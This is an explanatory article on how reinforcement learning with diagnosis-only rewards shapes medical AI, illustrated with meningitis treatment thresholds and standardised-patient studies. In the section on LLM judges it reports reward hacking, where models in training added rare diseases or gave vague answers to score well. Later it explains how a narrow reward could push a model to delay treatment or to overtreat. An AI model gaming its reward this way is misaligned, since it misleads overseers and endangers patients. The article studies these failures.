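# Medical AI rewarded only for the final diagnosis: what happens to testing, treatment and follow-up

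## What a reward for the right diagnosis scores and what it leaves out

Medical language models read a written description of a patient and write an answer, which may be a diagnosis, a list of tests or a treatment plan. Developers first train a general model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, including medical text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a large number of problems and a scoring program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that text resembling the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

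In medicine, the easiest reward to compute is whether the model named the right disease. A diagnosis-only reward is a training score based on that alone. Doctors also choose tests, start and stop treatments, judge how fast to act, decide where the patient goes next and arrange follow-up. This is all management, which a diagnosis-only reward doesn't score separately. Whether that omission does any harm depends partly on how training works.

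### How a reward changes a model

Much recent medical work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The usual method before it needed a second model, about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem instead. Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, who trained models on published medical cases, describe the loop in four steps:

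1. The model writes eight separate attempts at one question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt, and a judge scores it.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. The algorithm makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

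In the *DeepSeekMath* version, the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts name the right disease and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no information about which attempts to favor. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

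When the reward comes only at the end, every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages a sentence that orders a pointless scan as strongly as the sentence that names the disease. Over many attempts, the effects on the pointless scan should roughly cancel out, because it appears about as often in wrong attempts as in right ones. The same is true of anything else that doesn't affect the final answer, including things that matter a great deal to a patient.

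### Why medicine borrowed the checkable answer

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a model with a reward for correct final answers and a small format requirement. The model put its answer to each maths problem in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. Nobody had to write examples of reasoning for the model to copy. During training, its single-try accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

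Medicine lacked questions whose answers could be checked automatically, so researchers made some. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started from 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, removed the easy and ambiguous ones, and rewrote the rest as 40,000 open questions with a single correct answer. Exact matching did not work because the same disease can have several names, so they used another language model to decide whether an answer matched. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response without any reasoning 0. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (2025) applied the same scale to diagnosing disease.

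A language model in this role is called an LLM judge, and it is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task. The DeepSeek team refused to use learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because models in training tend to exploit them in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models added rare diseases to every list, which raised the chance of a match, or gave descriptions so vague that they fitted many conditions. The researchers responded by adding a penalty and tightening the judge's instructions, and a reward for the diagnosis alone needs similar safeguards.

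### Case challenges as a supply of answers

Exam questions are short and tidy. For harder material, researchers turned to case challenges, which are difficult published cases with a confirmed diagnosis that readers are invited to solve. The best-known series is the clinicopathological conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. An expert at Massachusetts General Hospital receives the history and findings and argues towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have tested diagnostic software on such cases for about half a century, and that almost all of those tests assessed only the final diagnosis.

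Training needs more cases than one journal series can easily supply, and the journal's cases require a licence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an open collection, *MedCaseReasoning*, from case reports, which are short articles in which doctors describe one unusual patient. They began with 98,994 reports and kept those that contained the word "differential", a sign that the doctors had weighed alternative diagnoses. A language model then rewrote each report as a question that ended before the details that gave away the answer. After further filtering, 14,489 cases remained. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them and judged that in 92% the final diagnosis was faithful to the article and a reader could reasonably infer it.

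The cases appeal to trainers because they are real and free, and each comes with an already confirmed answer. They are also about the right difficulty for GRPO. When Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, it named the right disease on a single try in 47% of the test cases, so a group of attempts would often have contained both successes and failures.

Buckley and colleagues point out that the journal's conferences exist for teaching and show an idealised version of expert reasoning, in which somebody has already chosen the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions present the patient at a single moment, whereas real diagnosis proceeds through tests, scans and responses to treatment. Ben Shoham and colleagues add that each case gives the final diagnosis only once, in wording that differs between reports, and that for rare conditions the diagnosis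 is often uncertain even in the published record.

### Two routes to the same answer

Written out, the diagnosis-only reward is short:

R = 1 if the disease named at the end matches the confirmed diagnosis, and R = 0 otherwise.

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the largest part of the reward for a model that orders tests over up to eight turns. The paper applies it to a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of questions, tests and decisions in one case, but the calculation uses only the last item.

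For example, a model might follow two different trajectories for a patient whose sudden breathlessness is caused by a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In one, it orders a CT scan at once, starts a blood thinner while waiting for the result, and admits the patient to a ward. In the other, it spends two days on blood tests, orders an invasive catheter study, gives no treatment and sends the patient home between appointments. Both trajectories end with the diagnosis "pulmonary embolism", so both earn a reward of 1 regardless of the difference in care. If they are in the same GRPO group, they also have the same advantage.

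The steps before the diagnosis can still affect what the model learns, but only by changing the diagnosis. If early CT scans lead to the right diagnosis more often, attempts with early CT scans will score higher on average and become more common. A diagnosis-only reward can therefore improve the workup (the questions, examinations and tests used to reach a diagnosis). It can rarely improve treatment this way, because treatment rarely changes the model's diagnosis. In a simulation built from a finished case report, the recorded test results stay the same whatever the model prescribes. In the reinforcement-learning version of *MedAction*, the model can only order tests, so it cannot treat the simulated patient.

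A model can also reach the right diagnosis through a poor workup. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, note that one model may gather the findings that justify a decision while another guesses correctly after a single question. Their experiments score a final action, such as approving a repeat prescription, but the same problem applies. A diagnosis-only reward is one kind of outcome-only reward, which is given once, for how a trajectory ends. The usual alternative is a process reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps such as a test that reduces uncertainty.

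A model trained on diagnoses may still manage patients well. It may have learned sound management in pretraining, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve this, although some training recipes, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, drop that penalty. The reward also doesn't determine how many tests the model orders. Extra tests carry no penalty, but once the diagnosis is clear they add nothing to the reward.

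### The decisions without a score

At least five kinds of decision fall outside the formula:

- The safety of tests. A child with suspected appendicitis can have an ultrasound scan, which uses no radiation, or a CT scan, which does. Either may lead to the right name. Radiologists have criteria for when to order imaging, partly to limit radiation, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions, but a diagnosis-only reward takes no account of them.
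- Timing. One case in *MedUPS* concerns a patient whose blood potassium stayed dangerously high despite treatment, and whose doctors urgently called a kidney specialist about emergency dialysis. A model that named the cause a day later would lose nothing. The patient might not survive the wait.
- Empiric treatment, which doctors begin on suspicion. With suspected bacterial meningitis they give antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because the probability of disease is already above the treatment threshold, the point where treating now is better than not treating.
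- Disposition, or where the patient goes next. A model can correctly identify a heart attack and still send the patient home. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents in general practice, counts a "missed referral" when the agent treats a patient who needed a specialist.
- Follow-up. A patient who leaves hospital on a blood thinner needs someone to check the dose, since too little risks another clot and too much risks bleeding. The diagnosis was finished days earlier.

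### Management reasoning

Medical educators have a name for the thinking behind these decisions. Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018), in *Management Reasoning*, a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, separated it from diagnostic reasoning and described five differences, among them that management changes over time and is the work of a team. A year later Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), in *Management Reasoning*, set out the contrast more fully for teachers of medicine:

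| | Diagnostic reasoning | Management reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Putting a label on a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results | Negotiating a plan, then monitoring and adjusting it |
| Right answers | Usually one, either correct or incorrect | Usually several reasonable ones |
| Patient's preferences and practical limits | Should not influence the answer | Nearly always influence it |
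| Contact with the patient | Not always necessary | Necessary, for communication and negotiation |
| Time | Possible to settle at a single point, given enough information | Expected to change |

*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* also describes management as more complex than diagnosis. It gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled diabetes, for whom the evidence favours several insulin injections a day. She lives alone, has little family support, and has arthritis so severe that she could not inject herself. Her doctor has to find a plan that is safe and that she can carry out. An AI rewarded only for the diagnosis would receive full marks before it had to find such a plan.

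According to CLOSLER's *Management Reasoning*, an essay for clinicians, management decisions often come before the diagnosis. A doctor often has to decide what to do while the diagnosis is still provisional.

The middle column of the table roughly lists what makes a reward easy to compute: one answer, fixed in time, that a judge can check without meeting the patient. Management lacks most of these properties, so trainers can leave it out for convenience even if they think it important. Judging it by patient outcomes doesn't easily solve the problem because, as CLOSLER also notes, a patient can do badly after a good decision and well after a bad one. Still, a plan can be unacceptable even when several others are acceptable. Ben Shoham and colleagues drew 21,874 questions about the next step in care from 5,535 case reports, using the next step recorded in each report as the reference answer.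 What the doctors did is not always what they should have done, but it gives a judge something to compare an answer with.

### Scores for measuring and scores for training

Researchers use such scores either to evaluate a finished model, which leaves the model unchanged, or to adjust a model during training. The same collection of cases can serve either purpose. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses the 897 test cases of *MedCaseReasoning* only to measure accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained models on their collection to imitate the doctors' written reasoning, without rewarding the diagnosis.

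Some projects score a model differently in training and in evaluation. Ben Shoham and colleagues trained with a rubric, a written list of criteria, that gave answers partial credit for being correct, specific, complete and grounded in the case. For evaluation they marked answers more strictly, as either right or wrong. *GPAgentBench-2K* reports management accuracy as a measurement and uses a separate safety penalty to steer the agent's final actions during training. Hua and colleagues evaluated their model with three judges other than the one that had scored its answers during training, and had a human expert check 50 cases, because a model that has learned to exploit one judge will score well with that judge.

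A training reward that omits treatment might make a model worse at treating patients, whereas an evaluation with the same omission only fails to measure how well the model treats them. To find out whether the reward had this effect, researchers have to compare how the model manages patients before and after training, or train copies of it under different rewards.

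## Suspected bacterial meningitis: treating before the diagnosis is certain

Bacterial meningitis is an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It can kill within hours, but the laboratory culture that identifies the bacterium takes a day or more, so doctors start antibiotics when they suspect the disease. A reward based only on the final diagnosis does not take that decision into account.

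### The first day

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman arrives at hospital with a fever, a headache, confusion and a weak right arm. The steps below follow the order in the World Health Organization's meningitis guidelines (WHO, 2025), but the clock times are illustrative.

| Time since arrival | What the doctors do | What they know about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Examine her and suspect meningitis | Her symptoms also fit a brain abscess, a viral infection of the brain and several other illnesses |
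| 20 minutes | Take blood cultures, which are samples that the laboratory incubates to see whether bacteria grow | Nothing new |
| 30 minutes | Give the antibiotic ceftriaxone into a vein, and ampicillin too because she is over 60 | Nothing new |
| 90 minutes | Scan her brain | No abscess or tumour is pushing the brain to one side |
| 2 hours | Perform a lumbar puncture, drawing fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle in the lower back | Nothing new until the laboratory examines the fluid |
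| 3 hours | Read the first results | Many white cells, high protein and low glucose make bacterial meningitis likely |
| 1 to 2 days | Read the cultures and adjust the antibiotics | The bacterium is pneumococcus, and the laboratory knows which drugs kill it |

The scan comes before the lumbar puncture because of her weak arm. An abscess or tumour could have caused the weakness, and a puncture can be dangerous when something is pushing the brain to one side. WHO lists other reasons to scan first, including a low level of consciousness, a first seizure in an adult and a severely weakened immune system. Patients with none of these should have the puncture straight away and antibiotics immediately afterwards.

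WHO advises doctors not to let a delayed test hold up treatment, and calls the first hour the golden period for starting antibiotics. In England, NICE's *Quality statements* (2024) also set a limit of one hour from arrival. NICE's guideline adds that doctors will usually do the tests before giving antibiotics, but may have to start treatment before the results come back.

Hospitals often do the puncture much later than this. McArthur, Drazich-Taylor and colleagues reviewed 101 patients with suspected meningitis at one British hospital (*Time from clinical suspicion to lumbar puncture*). The median time from suspicion to the first attempt was 15.6 hours, and only 5.9% of patients had an attempt within an hour. If doctors there had waited for the puncture before giving antibiotics, most of these patients would have gone untreated for many hours.

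### How sure a doctor needs to be

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to calculate the treatment threshold from the benefits and harms of treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It starts by giving a value to each of four outcomes:

- U1: the patient has the disease and receives treatment
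- U2: the patient does not have the disease and receives treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and receives no treatment
- U4: the patient does not have the disease and receives no treatment

If p is the probability of disease, the average value of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2. The average value of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Let B = U1 − U3, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and let C = U4 − U2, the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating is then better when

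pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

Djulbegovic and colleagues use H for the harm and write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which is the same quantity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that antibiotics benefit a patient with bacterial meningitis by 30 points and harm a patient without it by 0.3 points on average, through allergic reactions and other side effects. The threshold for treating is then 0.3 / 30.3, or about 1%. If the doctor thinks the woman has a 10% chance of bacterial meningitis, she should have antibiotics, even though she probably does not have the disease. For a mild infection, where the benefit of treatment is only 1 point, the same side effects would put the threshold at 23%.

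This formula compares treating with not treating at all, when no further test is available. A doctor in an emergency department usually chooses between treating now and waiting a few hours for the results. B is then the damage that the delay does to a patient with meningitis, and C is the harm from the few doses that a patient without it receives before the doctor stops them. If, for illustration, B is 3 points and C is 0.1 points, the threshold is about 3%, so the woman should still have antibiotics now.

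Pauker and Kassirer added a test to the model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both, which in the notation used here are:

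testing threshold = (1 − Sp)C / [(1 − Sp)C + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × C / [Sp × C + (1 − Se)B]

Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. Sp is its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. For an imaginary test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, with B still at 30 and C at 0.3, the testing threshold is about 0.06% and the test-treatment threshold is about 8.7%. The woman's probability of 10% is above both. Even a negative result would only lower it to about 1.2%, still above the 1% needed for treatment.

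She should still have the lumbar puncture. The model includes only one treatment and assumes that the test result affects only whether to give it. In practice, the result also helps doctors choose an antibiotic and decide how long to continue it. The model also leaves out the test's risks and costs, which de Rooij and colleagues point out can make testing a poor choice for a patient whose probability of disease is only just above the testing threshold.

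Estimating B and C is the hardest part. Calculations for tuberculosis of the lungs give a treatment threshold of about 2% to 3%, according to de Rooij and colleagues, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because they give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. Doctors' thresholds also depend on severity. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors read invented cases of patients with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. Their choices implied a threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, and close to 0% for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis.

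### The evidence on delay

Guidelines on how quickly to treat bacterial meningitis rely on evidence from hospital records, because withholding antibiotics from some patients for a randomised trial would be unethical. In *Longer than 2 hours to antibiotics is associated with doubling of mortality*, Eisen, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) searched for studies of adults who had caught the disease outside hospital. Eight of the studies they found had estimated the effect of delay, and seven of those linked longer delays to worse outcomes.

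One of the eight was a retrospective study of 123 adults treated at a single Canadian hospital (Proulx and colleagues, 2005). In hospital, 13% died, and the odds of death were 8.4 times as high for those who waited more than six hours for antibiotics (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 40.9). This is fairly good evidence that long delays are associated with more deaths, but the interval is too wide to estimate reliably how many more.

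The eight studies measured delay too differently for their results to be averaged, so Eisen and colleagues gathered the individual records of 659 patients, most of them Danish. They compared patients of similar age and sex who had been about equally likely to get treatment within a given time. The odds of death were 2.29 times as high when antibiotics came more than two hours after arrival (confidence interval 1.28 to 4.09).

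Such adjustment matters because the patient groups differed in more than waiting time. At the Australian hospital in the study, patients waited 0.9 hours for antibiotics on average and 8% died. In the larger Danish group, they waited 9.9 hours and 23.5% died. But the Australian patients were about 20 years younger, and half of them had meningococcus. Across the whole dataset, 6% of patients with meningococcus died, compared with 25% of those with pneumococcus. Researchers can adjust for age, but they can't fully adjust for how obvious the illness was when the patient arrived. Someone with vague symptoms may wait longer for antibiotics and also have a worse outlook for other reasons.

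In 2009, Swedish guidelines dropped confusion as a reason to scan a patient's brain before a lumbar puncture. *Adult Bacterial Meningitis* (Glimåker, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) used a national registry to compare 394 patients treated in 2005–2009 with 318 treated in 2010–2012. After the change, patients received adequate antibiotics 1.2 hours earlier. Mortality fell from 11.7% to 6.9%, and the share of patients with lasting problems fell from 49% to 38%.

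Glimåker and colleagues also estimated that each hour of delay raised mortality by 12.6% in relative terms. If that is right, treating patients 1.2 hours earlier would have lowered mortality from 11.7% to only about 10%, so something else probably contributed to the fall. According to MDedge's summary of the study, doctors often used a different antibiotic, meropenem, in the later period, and the diagnostic criteria were not specific. Patients in the two periods may therefore have differed in more than when they were treated.

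A later Swedish study found mortality of 4% after a prompt puncture and 10% when a scan came first. The Hospitalist considers it a major limitation that the study included only patients with confirmed meningitis. Studies like this can help estimate B in the threshold formula but not C, because nobody in them received antibiotics unnecessarily. WHO strongly recommends early treatment in hospital, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. This can be reasonable because, when the possible benefit is much larger than the possible harm, even rough estimates of each can put the formula's threshold far below the doctor's level of suspicion.

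### Two policies with the same reward

Suppose one model gives the woman antibiotics after 30 minutes. Another waits for the scan and the first lumbar puncture results, and treats her after three hours. Both then diagnose pneumococcal meningitis and earn a reward of 1.

If 10% of patients like her died when treated within two hours, and delay caused the whole association that Eisen and colleagues found, about 20% would die when treated later. That is probably an overestimate, given the problems with the evidence, but even a much smaller increase in deaths would be important.

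Early treatment would earn some reward in a simulator where patients could die before the model diagnosed the disease, but not in one built from a finished case report.

### How the reward could favour waiting

Early antibiotics can also make the diagnosis harder to confirm, because they kill the bacteria that the laboratory is trying to grow. Kanegaye and colleagues showed in 2001 that the spinal fluid of children with meningococcal meningitis could become sterile within two hours of the first dose.

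More recent studies show that the loss is only partial. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes 245 children with bacterial meningitis, of whom 85 had received antibiotics in the three days before their lumbar puncture. Blood cultures were positive in 48% of the pretreated children and 66% of the others, and spinal fluid cultures were also positive less often in the pretreated group. But the Gram stain, a dye that makes bacteria visible under a microscope, was positive about equally often in both groups (63% and 62%).

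The Italian study *Lumbar Puncture and Meningitis in Infants with Proven Early- or Late-Onset Sepsis* found that, among infants who had the puncture after starting antibiotics, the culture grew bacteria in 9 of 40 when the puncture came within 12 hours and in 4 of 79 when it came later. PCR, a test for bacterial DNA, detected some infections that the culture missed. In 55 infants who had both tests, PCR was positive in 19 and the culture in 6.

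A diagnosis-only reward could train a model to delay treatment to avoid this loss of information. Consider a hypothetical simulator in which antibiotics affect later test results and a judge accepts only the exact bacterium. If the tests identify it in 80% of patients when the puncture comes before antibiotics and in 55% when it comes after, and the model guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, waiting would earn an average reward of 0.90 and treating first about 0.78. GRPO would therefore make waiting more common. These numbers are invented, but the reward favors waiting because it counts only the diagnosis, and early antibiotics make the bacterium harder to identify.

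This would not happen in every training set-up. In a published case the test results are fixed, so the timing of treatment doesn't affect the reward. The effect would also be weaker if the judge accepted "bacterial meningitis" without the name of the bacterium, because doctors can often infer that much from the white cells and glucose even when the culture grows nothing. And a model that could do the puncture within minutes would not have to choose between a good sample and prompt treatment.

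The choice of training cases might introduce a similar bias. A case challenge needs a confirmed diagnosis, so a collection is less likely to include a patient who received antibiotics early, had sterile cultures and recovered without anyone identifying the bacterium, even if the treatment was excellent.

Patients also benefit from a firm diagnosis. Outside epidemics, WHO suggests that doctors who find no bacterium may stop antibiotics after seven days if the patient has recovered, with normal temperature, vital signs and mental state for at least 48 hours. Doctors can't distinguish a patient whose spinal fluid was sterile only because of early antibiotics from one who never had a bacterial infection, and both may receive a week of treatment. That is a good reason to take the few minutes needed to draw blood for culture before the first dose.

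### The harm of treating too readily

Most people with a fever and a headache don't have bacterial meningitis. Giving them all antibiotics would cause some allergic reactions and bowel infections. It would also encourage resistant bacteria, which mainly harm other patients later, and a trainer who scores one case at a time can easily miss that harm.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, describe a case where the threshold model favours waiting. A healthy woman of 40 comes to hospital with chest pain, and a routine test finds bacteria in her urine. She has no urinary symptoms and about a 6% chance of developing them. Under the model, antibiotics would be justified only if undertreatment were at least (1 − 0.06) / 0.06, or about 16, times as bad as overtreatment. They judge that it is not, and recommend waiting to see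 whether symptoms develop. At a similar probability of meningitis, the same formula would support immediate treatment because missing meningitis is so much more harmful.

Doctors have argued about this balance for years in treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2013 New York State required its hospitals to adopt protocols for treating it quickly, after a family there lost someone to it. *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis* describes the minimum requirement, a three-hour "bundle" of blood cultures, a blood test for lactate, and antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria. Seymour and colleagues published the first results in 2017, from 149 hospitals and more than 49,000 patients. Each hour of delay in completing the bundle was associated with a 4% rise in risk-adjusted hospital mortality. *Design and Implementation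 of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* cites this figure to argue for closer monitoring of emergency departments.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care, went further in 2018 with a one-hour bundle. According to *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, the hour began at triage, the first quick assessment, for patients arriving through the emergency department. Doctors often know very little about the cause of the illness at that point.

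The Infectious Diseases Society of America had already declined to support the campaign's 2016 guideline, which recommended antibiotics within an hour of recognising sepsis. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* explains that the society worried an hour might be too short for a proper investigation and that patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need. The same paper describes a study of children in New York, in which completing the whole bundle within an hour, including intravenous fluids, was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.59). For antibiotics alone, the odds ratio was 0.78 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.12), which is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. *Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients* reports that studies have also disagreed about whether the one-hour bundle as a whole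 lowers mortality.

The campaign's 2021 guideline kept the one-hour target only for people in shock or very likely to have sepsis. For people who might have sepsis but were not in shock, it allowed up to three hours, so that doctors could investigate quickly and give antibiotics only if they still suspected an infection. This follows the logic of the treatment threshold, because it gives doctors more time to test when sepsis is less likely and waiting is less dangerous.

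A trainer who wanted to encourage speed might add a bonus for giving antibiotics within an hour. A model could earn the bonus most easily by treating everyone. Suppose 1,000 people with a fever and a headache visit a clinic and one of them has bacterial meningitis. With the earlier illustrative values, treating all of them gains 30 points for that one patient and loses about 300 points across the other 999.

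Training only on confirmed cases of meningitis would hide this problem, because every patient has the disease and immediate treatment always looks right. To score timing fairly, a trainer would also need patients whose suspected meningitis turned out to be something else, and would have to judge each decision by how likely the disease seemed when the model made it.

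## Doctors visited by actors: correct diagnoses followed by wrong treatment

Doctors have to treat suspected meningitis before they know the diagnosis, but they can diagnose many common illnesses before treating them. If a correct diagnosis reliably led to the right treatment, rewarding a model only for its diagnoses would improve its treatment too. Researchers in India and China have sent actors posing as patients to doctors to measure how closely correct diagnosis and correct treatment are linked.

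### How the visits work

A standardised patient is an actor who presents the same illness in the same way to many doctors, who don't know which patient is the actor. In a typical case described in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2018), the actor complains of some fever and a cough that isn't improving, and gives further details only if the doctor asks. Within an hour or two of the visit, a supervisor uses a questionnaire to ask the actor what the doctor asked, ordered and prescribed.

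The researchers choose the illness each actor portrays, so they know the right diagnosis, and they decide before the visits what counts as correct care. Medical records offer neither advantage. If a doctor misdiagnosed a real patient, researchers can't use the record to compare the treatment with what the patient needed, a problem that *Simulated patients and their reality* describes in earlier Indian research. A record might show a sensible treatment for bronchitis in someone who had tuberculosis. Records also contain errors, and *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites research in which nearly a third of the recorded physical examination steps never took place.

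Studies that use actors are limited because actors avoid invasive tests and can't imitate visible signs of disease. Actors also usually make only one visit, so these studies reveal little about follow-up.

### Right treatment without a diagnosis

In 2012 Jishnu Das and colleagues published a study of 305 practitioners in Delhi and in villages in Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India. James and Ramanathan (2013) summarise the design in *Standardised patient study of primary healthcare services*. After 150 hours of training, 22 actors made about 926 visits. They described symptoms of unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack), asthma, or dysentery in a child who had stayed at home. In Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the practitioners had no medical training, and the average consultation lasted 3.6 minutes.

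Practitioners in Madhya Pradesh gave a diagnosis in only a third of visits, and 12% of those diagnoses were completely correct, according to the World Bank's *Shocking facts about primary health care in India, and their implications*. So about 4% of all visits ended with a completely correct stated diagnosis, while about 30% ended with the right treatment. At least 26 of every 30 correctly treated patients were not given a completely correct diagnosis. Counting the 41% of diagnoses that were partly correct lowers that minimum to 12 of every 30.

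Some of these practitioners may have recognised the illness without saying so, while others may have chosen a suitable treatment from the symptoms alone. The actors couldn't tell the two groups apart, and a reward based only on diagnosis would give neither group any credit.

Practitioners in Delhi did better on both measures (22% for diagnosis and 46% for treatment), but they were a convenience sample. James and Ramanathan point out that the actors knew which practitioners had qualifications, which may have influenced what they noticed and reported.

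### Right diagnosis, wrong treatment

The opposite failure is clearest in rural Bihar, in eastern India. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 practitioners there, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Interviewers first tested each practitioner with vignettes, or hypothetical cases. One interviewer played the parent of a sick child and gave scripted answers, while another recorded the practitioner's questions, diagnosis and treatment. Actors playing fathers of sick two-year-olds then visited the same practitioners without warning. For 178 practitioners the child had diarrhoea, and for the other 162 the child had pneumonia.

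The paper gives separate totals for correct diagnoses and correct treatments, but these still set a minimum for the overlap. Let D be the number of practitioners who diagnosed correctly and T the number who treated correctly. If D is larger than T, at least D − T practitioners must have made the right diagnosis and then given the wrong treatment, so

share treated wrongly after a correct diagnosis ≥ (D − T) / D.

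If T is larger than D, the same reasoning gives

share of correct treatments without a correct diagnosis ≥ (T − D) / T.

Applying these formulas to the figures from Mohanan and colleagues gives:

| Case | Correct diagnosis (D) | Correct treatment (T) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, vignette | 251 of 340 | 12 of 340 | 95% of correct diagnoses came with wrong treatment |
| Pneumonia, vignette | 196 of 340 | 30 of 340 | 85% of correct diagnoses came with wrong treatment |
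| Diarrhoea, actor | 6 of 178 | 0 of 178 | All 6 correct diagnoses came with wrong treatment |
| Pneumonia, actor | 13 of 162 | 21 of 162 | 38% of correct treatments came without a correct diagnosis |

Two features of the study make the 95% look worse than it might otherwise. The diagnosis was easy, because the local word for the illness means loose stools. The standard for treatment was also strict. The child needed oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that parents mix with water to prevent dehydration, and a practitioner who added an unnecessary drug failed. In the vignette, 246 of the 340 practitioners offered the salts, and 222 of them added antibiotics, which do nothing for a viral infection. If offering the salts had been enough to pass, the share of correct diagnoses with wrong treatment would have been between 2% and 37%.

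So most practitioners knew the main remedy for diarrhoea, and their most common mistake was to prescribe too many other drugs with it. Similarly, in the pneumonia vignette, most practitioners prescribed the antibiotics the child needed but added unnecessary drugs, such as allergy medicines. A reward for the diagnosis alone would not discourage these extra prescriptions.

Doctors in rural Sichuan, in western China, also diagnosed better than they treated. When actors described the symptoms of diabetes, 80% of the diagnoses but only 34% of the treatments were correct, as Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*. Only about 4% of the doctors specified type 2 diabetes, so a judge that required the type would have marked nearly all of their diagnoses wrong.

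### Tuberculosis, where the next step is often a test

A doctor usually can't confirm suspected tuberculosis at the first visit, so the researchers accepted a chest X-ray, a test of sputum (coughed-up mucus) or a referral as correct management. They did not mark doctors down for giving unnecessary drugs.

Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent actors to village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals in three provinces. Doctors managed 111 of the 274 visits correctly (41%) but mentioned tuberculosis in only 15% of all visits. They therefore did not mention it in at least 63% of the visits they managed correctly. This is less surprising than the result from Madhya Pradesh, because doctors order X-rays to find out what is wrong.

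A doctor who orders the right test may still miss the diagnosis. County hospital doctors managed 19 of 21 visits correctly, nearly always by ordering an X-ray. The researchers later showed county doctors an X-ray from a real tuberculosis patient whose case matched the actor's. Of those who had ordered an X-ray for the actor, only 32% mentioned tuberculosis.

Kwan and colleagues ran a larger study in Mumbai and Patna, India, with 24 actors and 2,602 visits. Practitioners managed 959 visits correctly (37%), and in 699 of those they gave no diagnosis. They managed 49% of visits correctly when they gave a diagnosis, right or wrong, and 34% when they gave none. Practitioners who offer a diagnosis may be more careful, so this difference doesn't show that diagnosing improves management.

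### What a confirmed diagnosis changes

A better test is to give practitioners the diagnosis and see whether they act differently. Satyanarayana, Kwan and colleagues did this at 622 pharmacies in Delhi, Mumbai and Patna in *Use of standardised patients to assess antibiotic dispensing for tuberculosis by pharmacies* (2016). One actor described two to three weeks of cough and fever. Another described a month of the same symptoms, brought a laboratory report that was positive for tuberculosis, and made clear that they didn't understand it. Nearly all the pharmacies received both visits. The correct response to both was to refer the patient to a doctor and supply no antibiotics or steroids.

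| | Symptoms only | Positive test report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct management | 13% | 62% |
| Referred to a doctor | 16% | 67% |
| Supplied an antibiotic | 37% | 16% |

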